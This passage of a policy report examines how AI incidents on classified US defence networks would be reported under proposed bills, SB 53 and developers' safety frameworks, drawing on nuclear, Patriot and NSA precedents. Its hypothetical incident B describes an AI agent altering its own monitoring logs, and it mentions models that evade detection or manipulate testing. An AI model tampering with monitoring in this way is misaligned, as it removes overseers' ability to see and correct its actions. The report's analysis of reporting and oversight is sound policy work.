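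State regulators would gain nothing directly. S. 4656 leaves the secrecy rules unchanged, so the obstacles to telling state officials about an incident on a Secret network would remain. But it preserves "any other reporting obligation imposed by law", so a contractor could not argue that reporting to the Pentagon excused it from reporting to California.

### Breadth, cost and trust

Contractors have good reason to worry about how much these bills would cover. Almost every new frontier model is better at hacking than the last one. If each improvement counts as a "materially increased capability for cyber offense", S. 4656 could require a report on every major release, and perhaps on unfinished models during training. The bill also covers failed attempts by foreign adversaries to break in, and large companies face attempted break-ins constantly. Having to file so many reports would cost the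 companies money, and officials could miss the serious cases among them.

S. 4656 addresses this complaint by requiring the Secretary to issue guidance with examples of covered incidents and factors for deciding what is material, to promote "clear, predictable, and consistent" reporting. But new contracts would need the reporting clause from day 30, and the guidance wouldn't be due until day 90, so a company could have to decide what to report for two months without it.

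The 90-day certifications in the Banks–Gillibrand bill would be a steadier burden, because a company would have to keep an accurate record of who can access its weights as staff join, leave and change teams. A false certification could also expose the company to a lawsuit for defrauding the government. Supporters can reply that a company with a $100 million military contract ought to know who can copy its models, and that the threshold limits the expense to firms that can afford it.

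In public, the sponsors have defended the bills mostly on security grounds. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working quickly to steal American technology, and that better reporting would give the Pentagon the "visibility" to stop insider threats. Gillibrand argued that the department was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", and that the results could be catastrophic. Banks's argument is strongest for the theft of model weights, because a quick warning could let the department look for the thief on its own systems. Gillibrand's concern also covers failures that involve no adversary.

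Companies' distrust of the department may be a bigger obstacle to reporting than cost. A company that reported a dangerous behaviour would give the department evidence that its product was a risk. Anthropic's dispute with the department makes that uncomfortable, because officials cited a question about the use of Claude as one reason for calling the company a supply chain risk. Under S. 4656, reports would go first to the office that Emil Michael held when he made that case. Unlike section 1501, the bill's reporting section has no protection against retaliation. A company would still have to obey the clause, but it could interpret "material" narrowly and describe as little as possible. Adding section 1501's protection to the Senate bills would be an easy improvement that contractors would probably welcome.

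### Incidents A, B and C under the bills

Section 1501 would cover incident A, in which a fabricated detail contributed to a deadly strike. The fourth part of the definition requires only that the system's behaviour could foreseeably have led to significant harm, so a false detail in a targeting summary should qualify even if an analyst had caught it in time. It should therefore also qualify in incident A, although the department might argue that the commander caused the harm. Someone would still have to trace the error to the model.

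S. 4656 fits A less well. Fabricating a fact could count as behaviour that poses a significant risk to the department's operations, but developers routinely warn customers that their models invent things, so the contractor could say it had already disclosed the behaviour. The bill might do more good before the strike, by requiring logs and continuous monitoring for AI that supports lethal targeting. The Banks–Gillibrand bill probably wouldn't cover A unless the regulations counted serious factual errors as worrying behaviour.

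The bills would make the most difference to incident B, in which an agent altered its monitoring logs. Under section 1501, it would count as an operation outside approved guardrails if the agent's approved limits prohibited editing the logs, and otherwise probably as a near miss. An administrator could no longer dismiss it by showing that no intruder was involved. Under S. 4656, the contractor could have to report it within 72 hours as an unauthorised alteration of a monitoring system, or within seven days as deceptive behaviour or an unauthorised autonomous action. A careful contractor would use the shorter deadline. The incident also resembles the safeguard evasions and unprompted actions that the Banks–Gillibrand bill covers.

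Incident C, the forbidden surveillance, is harder to fit into any of the reporting duties. Section 1501 covers a system that operates outside approved "legal" guardrails, which could include illegal surveillance. But the definition describes what the system does, and in C the system did what an authorised user asked. If the surveillance was lawful and broke only the developer's contract, the department could say it had never approved the contract's limit as a guardrail. The Senate bills' reporting lists cover security and model behaviour, but C involved no theft or model misbehaviour.

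S. 4656 would also help with incident C by prohibiting the department from using AI to track citizens and permanent residents in the United States, map their contacts or compile files on them, with exceptions for purposes such as cybersecurity and specific threats to military personnel. If the analyst in incident C had done any of this, the surveillance would break a statute as well as a contract. The department's intelligence oversight rules would then require a report, though the developer would have no right to see it.

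## What have developers themselves promised to disclose?

Frontier developers have already made their own promises in their safety frameworks, regardless of what Congress does with the defence bills. A company can promise more than the law requires, such as disclosing near misses, which California's definitions mostly leave out. But the company also writes the exceptions and can change its mind, and it can't lawfully promise to publish classified information.

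### Five frameworks compared

The research group METR proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

Anthropic's voluntary promises are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. Anthropic says it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and that this framework covers its response to safety incidents. OpenAI divides its promises in a similar way. According to OpenAI, its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April.

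For the other two companies, the table uses xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Both predate SB 53, and the companies may have promised more since.

| Framework | Government-only models | Promise about incidents | Whom the company would notify | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Not mentioned; risk reports cover "all publicly deployed models" and some internal ones | Investigates staff reports that it broke the policy; incident response is in the compliance framework | Its board, if a confirmed breach poses a material safety risk; public notice is optional | May redact because of "national security restrictions", contracts, trade secrets, public safety or privacy |
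| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not mentioned; covers models "deployed externally" and some internal use | Investigates the cause, scope and impact, then checks whether it must report | "Appropriate authorities", within legal deadlines | None stated for classified work |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Not mentioned; assesses a new model before its "first external deployment" | Monitors models after release, including "reporting of incidents" in its risk areas | Government authorities, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Some low-risk deployments can skip the assessment; none apparent for classified work |
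| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Not mentioned | May respond to an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control | Law enforcement agencies | May redact publications for national security, among other reasons |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Not mentioned | No specific promise apparent | Nobody named | None apparent |

None of the five frameworks appears to exempt classified deployments, and none expressly includes them. General terms normally cover every case that fits them, so a framework that doesn't mention classified work hasn't exempted it. A company that supplies a model to the Department of Defense has deployed it externally in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's promises should apply to a government-only model.

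Anthropic's wording is harder to apply to Claude Gov. Only national security customers can use the model, so it isn't obviously "publicly deployed", and it isn't an internal model either. Read literally, the policy lets Anthropic leave Claude Gov out of every risk report, although the company can choose to include extra models. This may be unintentional. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February, it described them as covering risk "across all our deployed models", which would include Claude Gov. In the current policy, Anthropic also predicts that the danger of sabotage by misaligned AI may in time apply to systems within government. The policy requires a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with it. A classified contract should therefore get some internal scrutiny even if no risk report mentions the model.

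Google DeepMind's framework may not require a new assessment when a model is modified to refuse fewer requests. After the first assessment, a later version needs another one only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that could undermine the earlier conclusion that the model's risks were acceptable. A military version that refuses far fewer requests than the commercial one, but is no more capable, could therefore go unassessed.

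The frameworks mostly deal with extreme risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. OpenAI uses the same figures for deaths and damage as California. Neither the fabricated detail in incident A nor the forbidden surveillance in incident C fits any of these risk categories. Incident B, in which an agent altered its monitoring logs, fits much better. OpenAI has a "loss of control" category that includes models able to evade detection, and Google DeepMind tracks "stealth and situational awareness" as a capability. But the companies use these categories mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so they might not tell anyone about an individual case of an agent altering its logs.

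OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan comes closest to a general procedure for incidents. OpenAI describes the plan as broader than the legal definitions, so A and B might both fall under it. The company would learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, then decide whether a law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". On a classified network, several of these sources would probably produce nothing. The phrase "appropriate authorities" is at least broad enough to include a cleared federal official.

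Google DeepMind's promise to inform governments is narrower than it looks in the table. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' policies, calls it a qualified commitment. It applies only if the company itself judges that a model poses a serious risk, and the risk must be unmitigated. If Google fixed the fault behind incident B within a week, it might conclude that it had nothing left to share.

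### How SB 53 hardens the promises

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The text the California Legislature passed lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

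California's law seems to have had some effect. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no information about any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. By May 2026 OpenAI had published one, which lists the law among the rules it was designed to meet.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same civil penalty as one that fails to report an incident. In principle, a company could therefore break the law over an incident that meets none of the act's four definitions. Suppose a developer's framework promised to investigate every agent that tampered with its logs. If the developer learned of incident B and did nothing, the attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise. The developer might reply that the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, and that an agent sorting maintenance requests posed no such risk.

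The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's promise to report to the appropriate authorities "within the required deadlines" commits it to little beyond obeying the law. Anthropic has designated its compliance framework, not its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, as its framework for SB 53, so breaking a promise in that policy is probably not in itself a violation of SB 53.

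The ban on false statements is broader. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement, in any document, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. If a risk report claimed that Anthropic monitored every deployment of Claude for dangerous misuse, the claim would be hard to defend, because the company can't see the prompts that users send to Claude Gov.

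When a company redacts its framework or a transparency report, it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, a company might write that it removed a paragraph about a government system to comply with federal law. If the system's existence were secret, even this note could reveal it.

The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Federal rules, however, normally let a contractor keep classified material for only two years after a contract ends, unless the agency agrees to a longer period. The developer could argue that federal law overrides California's rule, but it can avoid the conflict more easily by never putting classified information in a draft. It then has nothing to redact, and readers are not told that anything is missing.

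### Would a government-only model need a transparency report?

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Under the act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The Department of Defense and integrators such as Palantir are third parties. On a literal reading, then, a developer must publish a report even for a new frontier model that only the government can use.

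The definition excludes a model a developer hands over primarily for development or evaluation. The exclusion would cover the tests the department runs before accepting a model, but not daily use by analysts.

A developer could argue, though not very convincingly, that the Legislature was thinking of public products, since the report must give a release date and a way for people to contact the company. The Legislature could easily have written "make available to the public" and didn't. A stronger argument is that a government version is neither new nor substantially modified. The act leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. A company that looks only at capability could decide that training a version to refuse fewer requests doesn't count, while one that also considers safety behaviour would probably decide that it does.

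Most of the required contents would be harmless to publish. They include the model's languages, output formats, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer might be able to describe the intended use as "intelligence analysis for national security customers" without revealing any mission. It could put the information in the system card, the document of test results that companies usually publish with a new commercial model.

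If the model's existence were classified, the developer would have almost nothing left to publish and would have to rely on the act's exceptions for conflicting federal contracts and federal law. But the existence of a government model is not always secret. Anthropic publicly announced its Claude Gov models in 2025.

Developers publish a transparency report by the time the model goes into use, which is too early to describe an incident. The act doesn't require a new report when something goes wrong. OpenAI promises to update its reports as appropriate if a serious incident materially undermines its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act.

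### Voluntary disclosure

Much of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from posts that no law clearly required. This summer, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company concluded that the incidents exposed weaknesses in both the model's alignment and the company's own security, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, strengthened its test systems and imposed new requirements on the organisations that run such tests.

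A company can write a post like this because it has the logs and can decide what to publish. On a classified network, the department usually has the logs, and it has to approve what the company publishes about them. Developers also sometimes disclose an incident because they expect the victim or a journalist to disclose it first, which is much less likely when everyone involved has signed a secrecy agreement.

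Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports, which describe how criminals and foreign governments misuse their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. To publish such reports, a developer must be able to monitor its customers' accounts and be free to expose the people it catches. Incident C is a poor fit for a threat report because the user behind the forbidden surveillance works for the developer's own customer, not a foreign spy agency, and the developer may never see the requests.

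Public databases depend on information that somebody has already published. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, which is maintained by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, but its editors need a news story or similar source to support each entry. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents by scanning the news. Both could list the Minab strike, although AI's role in it is uncertain, but they could list incident B only if somebody leaked it or an official released an account.

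The OECD has also proposed common criteria for describing AI incidents, so that countries can compare their records. These criteria would help a government that had already decided to release an account of a classified incident, but they give no government a reason to release one. Companies can describe their safety practices through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Google's entry explains how it classifies risks and what its Frontier Safety Framework is for, but a description of procedures can be accurate and complete without mentioning any failures.

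Private sharing among developers looks more promising for incident B. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A tendency to alter logs could plausibly count as an exploitable flaw, and the members wouldn't have to tell the public about it.

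However, secrecy law restricts private messages to competitors as much as it does blog posts. Anthropic notes that the Forum also plans to share information with a wider range of outside organisations, which would make it even less suitable for anything close to a secret. The Forum would be most useful after a developer had reproduced the flaw on its commercial model and could describe that result freely. The Future of Life Institute says the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear, so outsiders can't tell whether members have ever shared an incident of this kind.

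In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur, so it evidently doesn't think voluntary disclosure is enough. The requirement would help with classified incidents mainly if the reports went to a federal office with cleared staff.

### Outside review of redacted evidence

Anthropic's policy sets out a procedure for outside review of its risk reports, in which reviewers can sometimes read evidence that the company won't publish. The company promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version and aims to justify it briefly.

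Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. It calls this kind of review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

Each reviewer gets a private version of the report and assesses its reasoning. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions are justified, whether they fairly balance the company's interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether the hidden material affects any point on which reviewer and company disagree. Anthropic must arrange a review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions keep the public from properly assessing the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most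 of Anthropic's board, can also request a review.

This procedure would be much harder to apply to incident B. Anthropic could show METR its research data because the data belonged to Anthropic, but the department controls the altered logs, which are on a Secret network. METR's staff would have to hold clearances and have a need to know. Government officials, not the company, would decide what the reviewers could publish.

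The policy lets Anthropic withhold material even from reviewers when the law prohibits sharing it, and it bars reviewers from disclosing national security matters. But Anthropic also promises to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which it could not do if the report contained a classified paragraph about one customer's network. The company would almost certainly leave such a paragraph out of every version, so reviewers could judge the redactions without suspecting that the incident had happened.

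### Can a company follow a framework that nobody can check?

Critics doubted these promises even for ordinary commercial models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify that a company follows its framework. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistle-blowers and the attorney general's suspicions, all of which are weaker when the evidence is classified. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic can't see enough of how Claude Gov is used to report on it.

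A sceptic could conclude that a developer can't honestly claim to follow its framework if the framework promises monitoring and a response to incidents, and the developer can do neither on a classified network. The claim would be true only for its other customers.

The companies can reasonably answer that much of what they promise happens before delivery. A developer can test a model on its own computers for hacking skill, knowledge of biological weapons or a tendency to deceive, and it can keep the results even if the customer's work is secret. The frameworks also allow different safeguards for different customers. OpenAI takes account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", and Google DeepMind considers "the scope of the deployment" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Vetted officials on a closed network are much less likely than members of the public to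 want help with a terrorist attack, so monitoring them less can be a sensible way to follow the framework.

The companies could add that the customer can do the monitoring. Anthropic already offers businesses a similar arrangement, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The logs stay with the customer, and Anthropic's employees don't review them. Some businesses didn't want outsiders to read privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and had their own staff with the right training and permissions. The department could make the same argument about intelligence, and it has plenty of cleared staff.

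This answer works well for the risk that a terrorist or criminal will misuse a model. It works less well for incident B, because vetting users doesn't stop an agent from altering its logs, and an agent on a military network may have access to more sensitive systems than one in an office. Testing before delivery helps, but Anthropic warns that models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". The company therefore also needs to know how the agent behaves in use. The department's staff could watch for misbehaviour, but they might not recognise it, and they have no general duty to report it to the developer.

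Monitoring by the customer is least reassuring in incident C, because the department would be looking for misconduct by its own personnel. Outsiders might not know which uses the developer had forbidden. A clause in Anthropic's usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, lets the company agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing those restrictions, so the company could follow its policy without the public knowing what it had allowed.

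A developer can honestly make a narrower claim, explaining how it tested the model before delivery and which safeguards it supplied, and admitting that it can't see what happened afterwards. Anthropic set some precedent for this candour in October 2024, when it listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late and running others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

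A developer can admit something about its classified deployments without revealing secrets. Anthropic has already told the courts that it can't monitor Claude Gov in use, and it could say the same in its next risk report.

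## How were accidents in other secret programmes reported?

No government has confirmed an AI failure on a secret network, so nobody knows whether a developer would keep its promises after one. The US military and intelligence agencies have much longer records of handling failures involving nuclear bombs, air-defence missiles, military aircraft and surveillance. Officials admitted within three days that one nuclear accident involved bombs, but the public waited 52 years for an official document on how close a bomb had come to exploding in another.

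### The lost bomb at Palomares

On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling plane above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland, but there was no nuclear explosion. A third bomb hit the ground without exploding, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean.

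News of the accident travelled quickly inside the American government. According to the official military history, *Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975), the American centre that coordinated help after nuclear accidents learned of the collision about two hours later. President Johnson learned of the four bombs over breakfast. American officials told Spain's general staff, air minister and foreign ministry about the accident that day.

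The public learned much less. The first official statement came eleven hours after the crash and did not mention bombs. But reporters could see airmen searching the fields with Geiger counters, and a Spanish guard told one of them that a nuclear device was missing. On 20 January the Air Force admitted that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons but said there was no danger to public health. The Department of Defense did not admit until 2 March, 44 days after the accident, that one bomb was still missing and that others had scattered plutonium. The Navy raised the missing bomb on 7 April, and about 100 journalists photographed it the next day.

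Spain was partly responsible for the delay. Washington had a fuller statement ready by 12 February and sent it to Madrid for approval, but a Spanish general objected to two points. The department released a statement only after the head of Spain's nuclear energy board had discussed the radiation with a newspaper.

American officers in Spain thought the silence was doing harm. The Air Force command there said that journalists without facts were turning to "speculation and outright fabrication". The US military mission in Madrid recommended issuing a statement as soon as possible after any future accident and admitting in it that nuclear weapons were involved. Even the Spanish government, which had known from the first day, was poorly informed later. The American commander at Palomares complained that senior Spanish officials were apparently learning more from the press than from the generals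 in charge.

The accident helped end the Air Force's practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, which stopped in 1968 after another B-52 crashed with four bombs near Thule in Greenland. The Department of Defense gave the two accidents as one reason, along with the cost of the flights and the arrival of better missiles. After the clean-up in Spain, Spanish surveys found areas that were still contaminated, and in 2015 the United States agreed to finish the clean-up, according to Physics Today's *US agrees to clean area in Spain contaminated by hydrogen bombs* (2015). Residents were still waiting for this in January 2026, according to Hockenos (2026), in *Sixty years later, Spain grapples with one of the most notorious nuclear*.

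### An exception for public safety

The location of a nuclear weapon is secret, and American officials normally refuse to confirm or deny that one is present, even when it is easy to guess. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) sets out the current exceptions. The officer in charge of the response must confirm that a weapon is present if the public is or may be in danger from it, and may confirm or deny that one is present to prevent widespread alarm. For accidents inside the United States, the 2015 version required officials to tell the public in both situations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the “No Comment” Rule on Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

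The department has had an instruction on the subject since at least August 1967, about a year and a half after Palomares, according to a summary of its *Nuclear accident and incident public affairs guidance*. Palomares may have prompted it. Abroad, public confirmation still needs the host government's agreement, so Spain could delay an announcement today as it did in 1966. But officials must notify the public authorities if people may be in danger.

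This rule is unusual because it requires an officer to reveal a secret without first asking whoever classified it. The officer only has to inform the department's press office as soon as possible. No similar rule appears to exist for AI, and one would be harder to write, because radiation endangers people near a known place, while a faulty model could endanger its users anywhere.

### Goldsboro and the official list

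Incident B, in which an agent altered its monitoring logs without hurting anyone, has more in common with an earlier accident, the breakup of a B-52 over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, but neither exploded. Five of the eight crew survived. The Air Force told the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*.

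Experts inside the programme soon learned otherwise. Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the bombs' safety equipment, examined the parts and reported in February 1961. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises its findings. The break-up of the aircraft had pulled out safety pins and started steps in both bombs that normally required a human. On one bomb, a switch in the "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion. On the other, the impact had turned the same kind of switch to "armed", but had also damaged its contacts so it could not work.

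In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The public first read the memo in September 2013, when the journalist Eric Schlosser gave it to the Guardian after obtaining it under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Jones wrote the memo to check a popular account of the accident, in which he found several errors. So people outside the programme had made similar claims for years, but they had no official document to settle the argument.

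In 1981 the US Department of Defense released summaries of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons since 1950. The Air Force had released 26 of these summaries in 1977. An explosion at a Titan II missile silo in Arkansas in September 1980 prompted the department to prepare the longer list, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013).

The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reproduces the summaries with critical comments. The Goldsboro entry describes the parachute that opened on one bomb and the uranium that nobody could dig out of the mud, but leaves out the switches. A reader would not guess that this accident was more dangerous than the others. The entire entry for an accident at sea in spring 1968 is "Details remain classified". The department also withheld the locations of accidents abroad, apart from Palomares and Thule.

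The total depended heavily on the definition of an accident. The department left out a case in which a nuclear warhead fell about eight feet aboard a Navy ship and was dented, because it counted this as only a "significant incident". A 1970s study found that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, according to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*. That figure includes weapons involved in events of any severity, while the department's total covers only serious accidents. Someone who saw only the official list would have a poor idea of how often things went wrong. An AI reporting law with a narrow definition could mislead people in the same way.

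### Learning in secret

The nuclear programme tried to learn from its accidents without telling the public. In the 1960s the Defense Atomic Support Agency, which managed nuclear weapons support for the military, circulated a restricted account of the accidents to commanders. One edition, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, replaced a version from March 1966 and was to be updated quarterly. It covered events reported by contractors and civilian organisations as well as the armed services.

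The weapons' designers had found it harder to get such information in the 1950s. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, relied on accident data that the military services were reluctant to share. Carlson recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel for reporting all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for developing the weapons. The National Security Archive could not establish whether or when the department did so. A frontier developer today is in a similar position, except that Sandia's staff had the clearances to read what the services agreed to send.

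Some repairs followed. After Goldsboro, Sandia's analysts urged the military to speed up a modification that removed the cords which had pulled out the safety pins. After Palomares and Thule, a review set a target of no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental detonation across the whole arsenal. But in the mid-1970s a formal review found that nobody could calculate how likely any weapon in the arsenal was to detonate in certain kinds of accident. Senior officials could have taken this as a reason to replace the whole arsenal, but they decided that more studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because no bomb had ever detonated by accident. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department did not accept their recommendations in principle until 1979.

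The engineers knew about the danger and described it clearly, but officials treated a run of near misses as evidence of safety. Nobody outside the programme could object, which is a weakness of learning from accidents in secret.

### The Patriot missiles

The closest precedent for incident A, in which a false detail from a model contributes to a deadly strike, comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and software to identify incoming missiles and shoot them down. In March and April of that year, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

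The Defense Science Board (2005), a group of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, investigated the system's performance. Its full report is classified, but it published a short unclassified summary. In the two shootings, the system had misidentified one aircraft as a missile built to attack radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The board could not always establish the exact causes, because the events were complicated and the data incomplete, but it found three shortfalls.

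The electronic system that was supposed to recognise friendly aircraft performed very poorly. It had already done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly. Patriot batteries also got too little information from other radars and command posts, so a crew could have to decide what was in the sky with little outside help. The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

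That design suited a heavy missile attack, when a crew has seconds to react. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

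The deaths became public quickly because two countries had lost aircraft, but the technical explanations took longer. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in May 2004. The American task force finished its work in June 2004, but its final report was still awaiting approval for release in January 2005, according to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005). The unclassified summary is dated that month, about 21 months after the shootings.

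The board heard from many of the people who could explain the failures, including Army and Air Force investigators. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, briefed the board on the system's performance in Iraq. A future AI inquiry could also hear from the model's developer.

The public could read what was wrong with the Patriot more easily than it could check how much the Army had fixed. The board expected many of the lessons to go into a successor called MEADS, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy it. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported in 2005 that a realistic evaluation of a Patriot battalion needed simulations that included friendly aircraft. It put the details of that year's missile tests in a classified report.

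### Two investigations of the same crash

Military aviation has an older way of handling the conflict between learning from an accident and holding somebody responsible for it. After a serious Air Force crash, two boards investigate. A safety board looks for the cause so that the service can prevent another accident, and a separate accident board, run by lawyers, prepares a report for the public.

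According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations*, the safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and discuss likely causes without having to prove them. The board passes its factual findings to the accident board, but not the confidential testimony or its own deliberations, which stay inside the Air Force. Under the services' joint instruction, the U.S. Air Force's *Participation in a Military or Civil Aircraft Accident Safety Investigation* (2004), the service promises to use a witness's information only to prevent further mishaps.

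Federal law makes the same division. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations* requires the services to release unclassified factual information from an accident investigation on request, before the final report, if certain conditions are met. Its definition of these investigations excludes the safety inquiry. A pilot's family can therefore expect a public explanation of the crash, but not a transcript of what the mechanic told the safety board.

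This confidentiality is separate from classification. The Air Force can withhold a mechanic's statement about a loose bolt even if nothing about the aircraft is secret, because the aim is to protect the witness from the consequences of speaking. In incident A, the analyst who trusted the model's summary might be much franker with investigators who could not use the answers to discipline anyone.

In its documents, the military mostly explains why the promise should make people more candid, without comparing what witnesses say with and without it. Civil aviation offers better evidence. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited American pilots to report safety problems, but many distrusted an agency that could also punish them. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the handling of reports. It removes names before sharing reports, and has since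 received more than two million. In Denmark, a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, says it received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before.

The Danish figures can't isolate the effect of confidentiality, because the new law also made reporting compulsory and managers took care to tell staff what they had done with the reports. A larger number of reports also doesn't prove that each one was more honest. Still, protection from punishment probably contributed to such a large increase.

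Even inside the service, confidentiality can also keep maintenance crews from learning why an aircraft crashed, though they seem to be among the first who need to know. Roza (2024) reports in *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* that in October 2024 the Air Force was only beginning an initiative to help these crews understand mishaps better, provided they kept the information secret.

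Manufacturers can also be denied evidence from safety investigations. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold confidential statements that an injured pilot and an airman had given to safety investigators. The companies that made the pilot's ejection equipment wanted the statements because he was suing them. A frontier developer could be denied evidence about incident A in the same way if the military copied this system without giving the developer a place in the safety inquiry.

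### The surveillance audit

Incident C, in which an authorised user uses a model for forbidden surveillance, has a precedent in the National Security Agency's compliance records. An internal audit in May 2012 counted 2,776 incidents over the previous twelve months in which the agency had collected, stored, accessed or distributed protected communications without authority. They ranged from serious violations of law to typing errors.

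To its credit, the agency had found these errors itself, but it was less open with its overseers. The audit and related documents contained details that it did not routinely share with Congress or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, according to Infowarrior's *Audit*, a copy of the Washington Post's story. In one document, staff were told to leave out details and use vaguer wording in reports to the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office, according to the Cyprus Mail's *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year*. In 2008, the agency intercepted a large number of calls from Washington because a programming error mixed up the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's international code, 20.

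The court depended on what the agency told it. Its chief judge admitted that its ability to police the surveillance programmes was limited, according to Nextgov's *Leaked NSA Audit Found Agency Broke Privacy Rules 'Thousands' of Times* (2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA broke privacy rules. Are latest revelations big, or same-old?* reports that in one case the agency used a new method of collecting communications for months before the court learned of it and ruled it unconstitutional.

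The public learned all this in August 2013, about 15 months after the audit, because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had given the documents to the Post. Six days after the Post's story, the Director of National Intelligence published several of the court's opinions, including one from October 2011 that appears to be the ruling on the new method. In it, Judge John Bates found that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The leak may not have been the only reason for the release, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already sued for that opinion.

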